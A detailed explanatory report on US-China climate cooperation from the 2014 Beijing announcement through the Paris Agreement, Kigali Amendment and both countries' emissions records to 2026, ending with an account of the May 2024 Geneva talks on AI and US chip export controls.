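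The announcement's phrase "in light of different national circumstances" appears, with an added "the", in the second paragraph of Article 2, which sets out the agreement's purpose. In the text that the UK government published, that paragraph says the agreement "will be implemented to reflect equity" and the principle of differentiation. Negotiators in Paris argued over the verb rather than the phrase. Most developing countries wanted the agreement to say that it "shall be implemented on the basis of" the principle, which would have made differentiation a legal test for every provision. Rich countries wanted it to say that the agreement "reflects" the principle, so that nobody could later ask for more. "Will be implemented to reflect" falls between the two. The phrase also appears in the preamble and in the provisions on successive pledges and long-term strategies.

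The 2015 statement probably contributed less to this outcome than the 2014 sentence did. Many other governments worked on the reporting rules, including South Africa, Switzerland and New Zealand. Xi's agreement with Obama did not persuade China's allies in the Like-Minded group. The group, which still included China, kept asking for separate rules for developing countries until the end of the Paris conference.

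### Entry into force

The Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, had formally joined. In the *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China*, issued on 31 March 2016, the two countries promised to sign the agreement on 22 April, the first day it was open for signature, and to join as early as possible that year. According to Wikipedia's *Paris Agreement*, 174 states and the EU signed that day. To count towards the threshold, a country also had to deposit a document with the UN stating that it accepted the agreement as binding.

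Obama and Xi brought their countries into the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016 in Hangzhou, where China was about to host the G20 summit. They handed their documents to Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, and called on other governments to follow, according to the White House. About two dozen countries had already joined, but most were small and together they produced about 1 per cent of global emissions.

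By the UN's official figures, China produced 20.1 per cent of the world's emissions and the United States 17.9 per cent, or 38 per cent together. Press estimates for the pair were often higher, partly because the UN used each government's latest official report and China's was several years old. The table shows how much of the other countries' 62 per cent the agreement needed in each case.

| Which of the two joins | Still needed from other countries | As a share of those countries' emissions |
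|---|---|---|
| Both | 17 points | 27% |
| China only | 35 points | 56% |
| United States only | 37 points | 60% |
| Neither | 55 points | 89% |

The agreement needed at least 55 members that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. If the United States and China had both stayed out, the remaining countries would have exceeded the emissions threshold by only 7 points, so Russia, which produced about 7.5 per cent, could have blocked the agreement alone. With both in, the EU and a few large countries were enough to meet that threshold. India joined on 2 October 2016 and the EU three days later, which took emissions past the threshold, and the agreement took effect on 4 November.

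The agreement took effect four days before the 2016 American election, sooner than almost anyone had expected. Until the last minute of the Paris conference, negotiators assumed that it would start no earlier than 2020, when the Kyoto Protocol's targets ran out, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Paris Agreement at Three Years Old*. The early start mattered because no country could give notice to leave during the first three years, which delayed Trump's first withdrawal until 2020.

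The way the United States and China joined the Paris Agreement is a strong case for the value of acting together. They deposited their documents at the same ceremony, so neither had to go first. Otherwise, either government could have waited to see whether the other would join, as each had waited for the other to cut emissions before 2014.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The two governments had already begun a similar sequence on HFCs, gases that had replaced refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. From 2009, small island states and then the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed limiting HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, but China and India resisted. In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi agreed to work towards a global reduction, and that September in St Petersburg they agreed to pursue it with other countries.

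The United States and China addressed HFCs in each of their later climate statements, and their promises became more specific. In 2014 they promised to "enhance bilateral cooperation" on HFCs. By September 2016, according to the White House, they had committed to an amendment that year, with an early first cut for developed countries and an early freeze and more financial help for developing ones.

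Governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, six weeks after the Hangzhou meeting. It binds developed countries to cut their production and consumption of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. India and several other countries with hot climates negotiated a later freeze, in 2028. China joined the amendment in June 2021. The US Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, just over the two-thirds it needed, and Biden completed ratification the following month.

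A non-binding understanding therefore led to a treaty with the Senate support that Kyoto lacked. The Senate's 1997 objections to a climate treaty largely did not apply to the Kigali Amendment, which also sets a schedule for developing countries and had the support of American chemical companies that sell the substitutes. Biniaz (2017), in *Taking Account of National Circumstances in Environmental Instruments*, groups the amendment with the Paris Agreement and a scheme for aviation emissions. Governments concluded all three within a year of each other. She writes that they "fall far from the Kyoto tree" because they allow for national differences in several ways, including the timing of commitments and the help that countries receive.

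The HFC case also shows the limits of the two governments' influence. The Sunnylands agreement ended China's opposition to an amendment that other countries had already proposed, but India opposed it for longer and received a separate timetable.

### How much the announcement caused

Most of the design of the Paris Agreement is older than the Beijing announcement. More than 80 countries sent the UN voluntary targets or plans in 2010, following the Copenhagen accord. At Cancún later that year, governments accepted that rich and poor countries could define their own pledges, though of different types. The Warsaw conference of 2013 then asked every country to prepare one. The day after the Beijing announcement, Forest Trends described Obama and Xi as the first big test of those rules. China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) noted that the EU had already pledged, in October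 2014, to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from the 1990 level by 2030.

The number of pledges that followed the announcement is weak evidence of its influence. Obama and Xi said in March 2016 that some 186 countries had put forward climate plans by the time the Paris conference opened, but the Warsaw conference had already invited all of them to do so before the announcement. The two presidents had hoped for pledges by the first quarter of 2015, but few countries met that date, and China submitted its formal pledge at the end of June. India was reportedly considering a peak year for its emissions when the Lima conference ended, but its October 2015 pledge did not include one.

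Other governments learned from the announcement that China had agreed to stop the growth of its total carbon dioxide emissions. The Warsaw rules let China choose any target it liked, and its earlier one had limited only emissions per unit of economic output, which allows total emissions to rise for as long as the economy grows. Xi made the new commitment in Beijing without asking for aid in return. Friedman (2014), in *Led by US, China, Diplomats Teeter on the Edge*, reported from Lima that delegates from rich and poor countries alike thought this had changed the talks. The commitment also weakened the standard American complaint that an agreement would leave out the largest emitter.

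Opinions differ on how quickly the announcement took effect. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that countries had too little time before Lima to shift their positions, but cited the borrowed wording as an example of a more immediate effect. Figueres went further, telling Beijing Review (2014) that the climate problem could not be solved without the announcement, although it would not be enough on its own. She was running the talks at the time and had reason to encourage the two largest emitters. According to the review *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement by Todd Stern*, Stern's own book traces a direct line from the bilateral deal to Lima and then to Paris.

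The Lima wording is the best-documented link between the announcement and the Paris Agreement, but another formula might have worked. American negotiators in Lima were already arguing that duties should follow "varying national circumstances", and Biniaz had other phrases ready. But they could not secure China's consent alone. The Like-Minded group regarded the chairs' draft as an attack on the convention and would probably have distrusted a new American phrase too. The group found it much harder to reject a sentence that Xi had approved and Xie was recommending. Without that sentence, governments might have left Lima with no decision and started 2015 with less trust and less time. They would probably still have reached some agreement in Paris, since self-chosen pledges were already the only model that both Washington and Beijing accepted.

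Some climate campaigners thought the announcement had done damage. Walden Bello, a member of the Philippine House of Representatives, argued in ZNetwork's *How the US-China Deal Subverted the Lima Climate Talks* that the announcement set an example of voluntary targets, chosen in secret, and so ended hopes of mandatory cuts. Lidy Nacpil of the campaign group Jubilee South called the Lima outcome "another fatal step in the strategic retreat from the Kyoto Protocol". Pablo Solón, formerly Bolivia's ambassador to the UN, complained that nothing would happen to a large polluter that missed its target.

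Neither Washington nor Beijing would have accepted mandatory cuts. A treaty with binding targets needed 67 votes in the Senate, where Republicans were about to take control and nearly half the members soon voted against a statement that human activity causes climate change. China had resisted outside review at Copenhagen, and the Like-Minded group helped keep a formal review of individual pledges out of the Lima decision. In Paris a year later, the EU and small island states wanted a legal duty to achieve each pledge, but the United States, China and India all opposed it. According to Bello's own article, Canada, Russia and New Zealand had abandoned Kyoto without any penalty, which weakens the case for mandatory cuts.

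The campaigners' complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Solón argued that the six words would dilute countries' responsibility for their past emissions. The Paris Agreement does mention equity, and it still requires developed countries to provide finance. But "national circumstances" can be a reason to do less as well as more, and a rich country could cite a hostile legislature or a large coal industry to justify doing less. Poorer countries had no part in drafting the phrase. According to ZNetwork, many of them felt that they had no choice but to accept the Lima decision once China had backed it, and that China had left them "high and dry".

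## What became of the climate pledges and the climate talks

The 2014 announcement set the United States a target of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated from energy and economic data that they were only 18 per cent below that level in 2025. Emissions rose by 2.4 per cent that year, faster than the economy grew. The United States faced no penalty for missing its target, as Solón had predicted of large polluters. China met its target for non-fossil energy five years early and may also have passed its emissions peak.

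### The American shortfall

As CBS News noted, the American target was for net emissions, which are emissions minus the carbon dioxide that forests and soils absorb. Without that subtraction, emissions in 2023 were about 17 per cent below the 2005 level. A University of Maryland team's *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* put net emissions in 2024 at 5.3 billion tonnes. The projections in Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2025* imply a 2005 net level of about 6.5 billion tonnes, which would make the Maryland figure 18 or 19 per cent lower. The estimates differ by a percentage point or two, but by any of them the United States missed its target by roughly 500 to 650 million tonnes a year.

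An official emissions figure for 2025 may never appear. The EPA would normally publish it in spring 2027, but it has stopped issuing its annual inventory. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, had to file a freedom of information request to get the finished edition covering emissions up to 2023. EDF (2026) reported in April that the agency appeared not to have started the next one. While the government published the data, anyone could check a numerical target. Universities and private firms now estimate emissions instead, though Rhodium relied on the EPA's data.

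To meet the pledge, US emissions had to fall by 2.3 to 2.8 per cent a year after 2020. According to Rhodium, they have fallen by about 1 per cent a year since their peak in 2007, so the pace did not double as Obama had promised. Most of the fall came from electricity, where coal generation has shrunk by 64 per cent since 2007 as cheap gas, and later wind and solar, replaced it.

US emissions rose in 2025. A cold winter raised emissions from buildings by 6.8 per cent, and utilities burned more coal as the benchmark price of natural gas rose by 58 per cent and data centres and other large customers used more power. The United States would have missed its 2025 target even without this rise, because its 2024 emissions were about 20 per cent below the 2005 level, according to Rhodium's figures.

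Trump's second term does not explain it either, since Rhodium found that his policies had no meaningful effect on emissions in 2025. They matter more for the years ahead. In 2024 Rhodium expected emissions to be 38 to 56 per cent below the 2005 level by 2035. After Congress cut clean-energy tax credits and the administration began repealing climate rules, Rhodium lowered that range to 26 to 35 per cent. In the slowest case, the United States would reach Obama's 2025 target ten years late. Semafor's *US emissions reductions fall short of Biden-era goals* (2026) reported in July that Rhodium's updated outlook puts the fall by 2040 at 27 to 41 per cent.

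### The power-plant rule in court

In August 2015 the EPA finished the Clean Power Plan, which American negotiators had been able to cite in 2014. The final version raised the planned cut in power-plant emissions to 32 per cent by 2030. More than two dozen states sued. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to freeze the rule while the case continued, the first time it had frozen a regulation before a lower court had ruled on it.

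Trump's EPA repealed the rule in 2019, before it had applied to any plant. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *West Virginia v. EPA* that Congress had not authorised the rule's approach of setting limits that would force utilities to switch from coal to other sources. Biden's EPA wrote a narrower rule in 2024, which Trump's EPA proposed to repeal in 2025. In February 2026, according to ALL4's *2025 Annual U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*, the agency also repealed its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

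By 2019 power companies had cut their carbon dioxide emissions to about a third below the 2005 level, a deeper cut than the frozen Clean Power Plan would have required by 2030. They closed coal plants because gas, wind and solar had become cheaper, with help from federal tax credits. The sceptic can fairly say that the pledge deserves little credit for this large cut. It also means that the Court did not cause the 2025 shortfall, which lies mostly in transport, buildings and industry, where emissions have fallen much less.

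The Court's order in February 2016 gave Xi reason to doubt that the United States would meet its target. Seven weeks later he and Obama still jointly promised to sign the Paris Agreement, and in September their two countries joined it together. China's decision to join evidently did not depend on whether the American rule survived.

### Leaving Paris, returning and leaving again

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that China could keep raising its emissions for thirteen years, nearly the same objection Republicans had made to the 2014 announcement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal until they had been in the agreement for three years, so his government had to wait until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after the presidential election. Trump also stopped payments to the Green Climate Fund.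 Obama had delivered $1 billion of the $3 billion US pledge mentioned in his 2015 statement with Xi, and Biden paid another $1 billion in 2023.

Biden signed the papers to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021. That April he promised to cut emissions to 50 to 52 per cent below the 2005 level by 2030. In December 2024, after Trump had won the election, Biden added a target of 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. These promises were much larger than Obama's, but Biden had no better way than Obama to bind his successor to them.

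Trump gave notice again in January 2025. This time no waiting period applied, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In early January 2026 he also ordered the United States out of the 1992 UN climate convention, the treaty under which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were adopted. That exit is due to take effect in 2027.

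Leaving the convention could have a longer effect than leaving the Paris Agreement. A president can rejoin Paris alone, as Biden did, and membership resumes after thirty days. But only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and the Senate approved the convention by a two-thirds vote in 1992. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention based on that vote or would need a new one. If a new vote is necessary, a return to Paris would need Republican support in the Senate, which Obama designed his pledge to avoid needing.

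The United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate conferences of 2025 and 2026. Democratic lawmakers and governors, whose party had just won the congressional elections, still attended the 2026 conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. They promised that the country would return to the agreement "with humility", Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. She quoted the environment minister of the Marshall Islands, who said his country looked to the United States for leadership but that state and local decisions could also make a major difference. The conference ended without a formal pact, and China's foreign ministry expressed disappointment, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

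In 2014, David Victor wondered whether Obama's pledge would turn out to be the country's or only his own. Since then, the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once, each time after the presidency passed from one party to the other.

### Whether China's emissions have peaked

China had promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), thinks their highest point so far came in March 2024. *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimated that emissions fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025. They rose by 2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and fell by 1 per cent in the second. *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) found that they fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter, the largest quarterly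 drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. Emissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 0.5 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025.

Other researchers are more cautious. Agora Energy China's *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026), which counts a wider range of industrial emissions, estimates that China's emissions rose by 0.5 per cent in 2025 and describes a plateau, with no sustained decline yet. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.9 per cent in 2026 after two years of slow growth. On that count, 2025 is the highest year so far, and a single year's fall is weak evidence of a peak. Glen Peters, who worked on the projection, said of the world total that a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change".

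China's emissions have appeared to peak before. Fossil fuel use declined for a time in the 2010s, but emissions rose again after the government stimulated the economy, according to Inside Climate News' *China Could Reach Peak Greenhouse Gas Emissions Sooner Than Beijing Planned*. Whether a plateau proves to be a peak therefore depends on what is holding emissions down, and three causes stand out.

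One is clean power, the kind of structural change Peters had in mind. In the third quarter of 2026, solar, wind and nuclear output grew by more than twice as much as demand for electricity, and coal-fired generation fell by 3.3 per cent. China added a record 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to *China* by Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates governments' climate policies. That was about half of the clean capacity the White House had expected China to need to build between 2014 and 2030.

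Another is the long slump in construction, which has cut cement output to its lowest level since 2010 and steel output to its lowest since 2018. Climate Action Tracker attributes these falls mainly to weak demand and sees little change in how the factories work. A new building boom could reverse them.

The oil shock is the most recent cause. After the war on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, China's oil use fell by about 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026*, observed that this was the first time a fall in oil use had been enough to bring down the country's total emissions. Electric vehicles accounted for about a third of the drop in oil use in the first half of the year, and he thinks drivers are unlikely to go back to petrol. The rest came from slower growth in chemicals and from people and businesses adapting to high prices,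 which may not last.

China's growing coal-to-chemicals industry is pushing up its emissions. Companies make plastics and other chemicals from coal partly because the country imports more than 70 per cent of its oil. They used 15 per cent more coal for this in 2025. Climate Action Tracker estimates that without the increase from the chemical sector, China's emissions would have fallen by about 2 per cent that year instead of 0.3 per cent.

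On balance the evidence favours a peak in China's emissions well before 2030. The International Energy Agency also expects one under current policies, according to Carbon Brief's summary of its latest outlook. But a cautious government still has reasons to wait before declaring one. Energy Connects' *China Sets Cautious Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms* reports that Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in March 2026 that China would achieve a peak before 2030 "as planned". He did not claim that it had already happened.

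When Obama and Xi announced their targets in 2014, they did not specify how high China's emissions would peak. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the peak would be 25, 15 or 10 per cent above the 2014 level, a difference he called enormous for the climate (Busby 2014). China now emits some 12 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, about 32 per cent of the world total, up from roughly 10 billion in 2014. If this is the peak, it is more than a fifth above the 2014 level, close to the worst of Levi's three cases.

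### The 20 per cent goal

China's other target in 2014 was to get around 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Agora Energy China puts the share at 21.7 per cent in 2025. The government's plan for 2021 to 2025 had brought the goal forward, aiming for around 20 per cent by 2025, as Xinhua's *China advances green transition, global energy cooperation in 2021-2025* (2025) reported.

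China's fossil fuel use grew even though it met the target, as could be predicted from the 2014 figures. Its total energy use rose by nearly half between 2013 and 2025, while the non-fossil share rose from 9.8 to 21.7 per cent, so it burned over a quarter more fossil energy in 2025 than in 2013.

Industrial strategy explains more of this success than diplomacy does. China's government backed solar panels, batteries and electric cars to build export industries and rely less on imported oil. By 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker, these and related industries accounted for more than a third of the country's economic growth. China would have had the same motives, and the same 20 per cent goal, without the announcement.

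The pledge may still have helped inside the Chinese government. Since 2014 Beijing has strengthened the system that passes national targets down to the provinces. From 2026 it rates every province each year on measures including total carbon emissions and coal use, and the ratings affect officials' careers. An international promise makes it easier for the central government to insist on such rules, though outsiders cannot measure how much easier.

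Setting a date for peak emissions without limiting their level can also encourage increases before that date. In 2021, Chinese officials warned local governments not to use the years before 2030 to raise their emissions. Companies have kept building coal plants at near-record rates, and another 204 gigawatts was under construction in mid-2026, though the plants run for fewer hours each year.

China did miss a climate target that was not part of the 2014 announcement. It had planned to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The official yearly figures add up to a cut of 12.4 per cent, Agora estimates 14.3 per cent, and the government's planning agency claimed 17.7 per cent without explaining its method. Officials changed the definition during that period. Climate Action Tracker says the new one leaves out fossil fuels that factories use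 as raw material, the fastest-growing source of emissions. Outsiders now find it harder to check climate promises in both countries, because China changed its measure and the American government stopped publishing the data.

### China's response and its 2035 target

China stayed in the Paris Agreement after Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. In September 2020, six weeks before the American exit took effect, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. "Before 2030" was firmer than the 2014 wording, "around 2030", which reporters had asked about at the time. Xi made the promise without a matching American pledge, when relations between the two countries were very poor.

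He responded to the second American exit in a similar way. In September 2025, a day after Trump had called climate change a con job at the UN, Xi announced China's national pledge for 2035 by video to a summit in New York. China submitted it formally that November. The main points, which Climate Analytics' *What is China's pathway to limit global warming to 1.5°C?* reproduces, are:

- net emissions of all greenhouse gases 7 to 10 per cent below their peak, "striving to do better";
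- a non-fossil share of more than 30 per cent of energy use;
- 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, more than six times the 2020 level.

This is China's first pledge to cut its total emissions and its first to cover all greenhouse gases. In 2014, Xie had treated this type of target as American. China's adoption of it narrowed the distinction between the two countries' duties in practice, though China still defended that distinction in principle.

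The targets are modest. Climate Action Tracker judged that China would meet the emissions target with existing policies, so the target was unlikely to drive emissions down further. For example, China had 1,840 gigawatts of wind and solar at the end of 2025, so reaching its goal of 3,600 takes about 176 gigawatts a year, well under half of what it added in 2025. The baseline for the emissions cut is also vague, because it is a future peak, and a higher peak would make the target easier to meet. According to Agora, if emissions did peak in 2025, a fall of 0.7 to 1 per cent a year would be enough.

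Chinese leaders usually set targets they expect to exceed, and they did so again with Xi's target. The International Energy Agency expects China's energy emissions to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, considerably more than he promised. Defenders of the target can argue that a government that exceeds modest promises is a better partner than one that makes large promises and then withdraws. But a low target gives other countries little to respond to, and with the United States absent, no other government had enough influence to press China for more.

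### Glasgow, Taiwan and Sunnylands

High-level climate talks between the two governments stopped under Trump, and Biden revived them in 2021. He made Kerry his climate envoy, and China brought back Xie. On 10 November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the two envoys surprised other delegations by announcing the U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s.

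Unlike the 2014 announcement, this joint statement contained no new figure for either country's emissions. China said it would write a national plan on methane, a strong greenhouse gas that escapes from coal mines, gas wells and farms. It declined to join a pledge to cut methane that more than a hundred countries had just made. China also promised to reduce its coal use between 2026 and 2030 and to try to speed this up. The United States set a goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035. The two governments agreed to create a working group on climate action in the 2020s, and each intended to submit a pledge for 2035 in 2025.

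China has since weakened its commitment on coal. In 2021 Xi spoke of gradually reducing coal consumption, but Myllyvirta reports that China's plans for 2026 to 2030 now say it should "enter a plateau" in that period. CREA's *China Climate Transition Outlook 2025* (2025) reports that the new national pledge also omits the promise to reduce coal use. The United States has retreated from its goal as well. Carbon-free sources supplied 42 per cent of its electricity in 2025, and its government no longer wants to raise that share.

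The working group had not properly started when the relationship broke down over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate. Kerry objected that China was punishing the whole world, and poorer countries in particular, for a bilateral quarrel. Foreign minister Wang Yi had warned him the year before that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

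Two days after the suspension, the US Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. China later installed record amounts of solar power. Neither government's domestic policy seems to have depended on the talks, so the suspension probably had little effect on emissions at first. It did delay joint work on problems such as methane, where neither side had much experience.

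Biden and Xi agreed in Bali on 14 November 2022 that their officials should resume climate talks, but the officials took another year to produce a joint statement. Kerry spent several days in Beijing in July 2023 and left without an agreement. Xi told a conference that week that China alone would decide the pace of its climate policy. Kerry and Xie met for four days in November at Sunnylands, the California estate where Obama and Xi had made their HFC agreement ten years earlier. They published the Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis on 14 November, a day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco.

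The Sunnylands text was more specific than Glasgow about electricity. Both governments supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and they expected to build enough renewables at home to cut power-sector emissions in absolute terms during the 2020s. China had not accepted an absolute cut in that sector in any earlier text with the United States. The two governments also agreed that their 2035 pledges would cover every greenhouse gas and the whole economy, and each promised at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030. American officials had wanted China to stop approving new coal plants, but the text did not commit it to do so.

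Some of this happened. All governments adopted the tripling goal at the UN conference in Dubai a month later. China's coal-fired generation fell by 1.9 per cent in 2025, the first decline since 2016, although it rose again in early 2026 because grid operators could not use all the available wind and solar power. China's 2035 pledge, made eight months after Trump returned to office, covers all greenhouse gases, as Xie had agreed at Sunnylands. This is the clearest case of one side keeping a promise from a joint climate statement after the other had withdrawn. China may have planned to widen its target anyway, but it could have cited the US withdrawal as a reason not to.

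### The working groups and the research centre

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center was the oldest and least political of the joint bodies. Obama and Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set it up in 2009 so that laboratories and companies from both countries could work together on coal, vehicles and buildings. The 2014 announcement extended it to 2020. It continued through most of Trump's first term because its funding was already in place, but the two governments did not agree on another phase and the centre closed.

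The climate working group that Kerry and the Chinese state councillor Yang Jiechi started in 2013 reported to the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. It ended after Trump and Xi replaced that dialogue in 2017 with four new ones, none of them on climate. Officials stopped meeting, so neither government had to announce that it was abolishing the group. China's suspension of climate talks in 2022 was more abrupt but did less lasting damage, because Beijing had named the dispute behind it and could lift the suspension when relations improved.

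The working group promised at Glasgow did not begin work until after Sunnylands. Kerry and Xie both retired around the start of 2024, and Podesta became the American co-chair opposite Liu Zhenmin. The group met in Washington in May 2024 and in Beijing that September, and discussed methane, the power sector and the two countries' upcoming pledges for 2035. Podesta's role ended with the Biden administration.

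By late 2026 there was probably no official climate channel left between the two governments. Trump had appointed no climate envoy, and in 2025 the State Department closed the office that ran its climate negotiations, so Liu had no American counterpart. This evidence is indirect, because diplomats can still raise the subject privately in embassy meetings. Some lower-level contact also continues. California, for example, has climate agreements with China's environment ministry and several provinces, but a governor cannot commit the United States to a target.

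Energy still comes up at the leaders' meetings. On 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising to increase the supply of refined petroleum products. Bloomberg, cited by Carbon Brief, found no specific amounts or dates in it.

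## The Geneva talks on AI, May 2024

On 15 November 2023, the day after their envoys published the Sunnylands climate statement, Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California. They agreed that their governments would hold their first formal talks on AI, though the press had expected a much bigger agreement.

### Expectations and outcome at Woodside

The previous weekend, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had reported that the two presidents would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Its article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang), cited unnamed sources and called the pledge a landmark agreement. The story raised hopes of a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense (2023), an American news site.

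The nuclear part was plausible because Washington had already declared that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research institute, also told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to discuss the subject with China. A ban on autonomous drones was much less likely because both armed forces were developing them. That August the Pentagon had started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

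The presidents announced neither ban. The White House readout had one sentence on AI, in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed the talks alongside a new working group on illegal drugs and did not mention the risks of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the result "a modest deliverable" and noted that nobody had explained what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

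Biden and Xi also began a dispute that their officials would continue in Geneva. Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests. Biden replied that the United States would keep preventing its advanced technology from being used against its own security. Beforehand, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* had quoted the newsletter writer Bill Bishop, who had heard that Beijing wanted an AI working group so that it could "complain about tech controls".

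Arranging the first meeting took another five months. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, and Wang Yi agreed to it in Beijing in April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

### The chip controls

US export controls restrict Chinese users' access to advanced chips. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of these chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful chips to China, and said it would normally refuse applications. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The South China Morning Post (2024) described this as an attempt to choke off China's access to AI technology.

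The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange, so the rule now covered the A800. It also added a measure of computing power relative to a chip's size, to stop buyers from evading the rule by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which by the rule's measure had about 15 per cent of the computing power of the H100, its best chip for AI training at the time.

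Biden had also ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies in August 2023 (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). A week before the Geneva meeting, the Commerce Department withdrew licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

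American officials defended the controls as a security measure. One told reporters before the talks that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. China planned to object to the controls in Geneva, but the official said, "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation."

### Seven hours in a hotel

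The talks took place on 14 May 2024 and lasted seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). On the same day in Washington, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including 100 per cent on electric cars.

Tarun Chhabra, head of technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the chip controls. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. Neither government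 listed its defence ministry among the participants.

The two governments had announced slightly different agendas the day before. The White House said the officials would discuss how each government understood and dealt with the risks of advanced AI systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". Yang could use the last item to raise the chip controls.

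The Americans kept their public aims low. A senior official told reporters that the talks were "not going to be focused on any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (Keaten, 2024) reported that the Americans planned to describe their own safety policies, which included voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and required safety tests. They also wanted to learn whether every country could accept some of the same rules. Another official told the South China Morning Post that engaging seriously with China would make American ideas about AI more credible in much of the world, which gave Washington a reason to hold the meeting even if China agreed to nothing.

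Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and were quickly disappointed. According to the newspaper's article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". He also thought they found such dangers abstract because Chinese companies were concentrating on using AI in industry, while American companies were racing to build systems that could match people at any intellectual task.

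Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested as it seemed. He said Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that China was behind because it lacked computing power rather than because it had chosen another path. If he is right, the indifference in Geneva may partly have been a bargaining position, since a government that wants chips has little reason to admit that it shares the other side's fears before it is offered anything.

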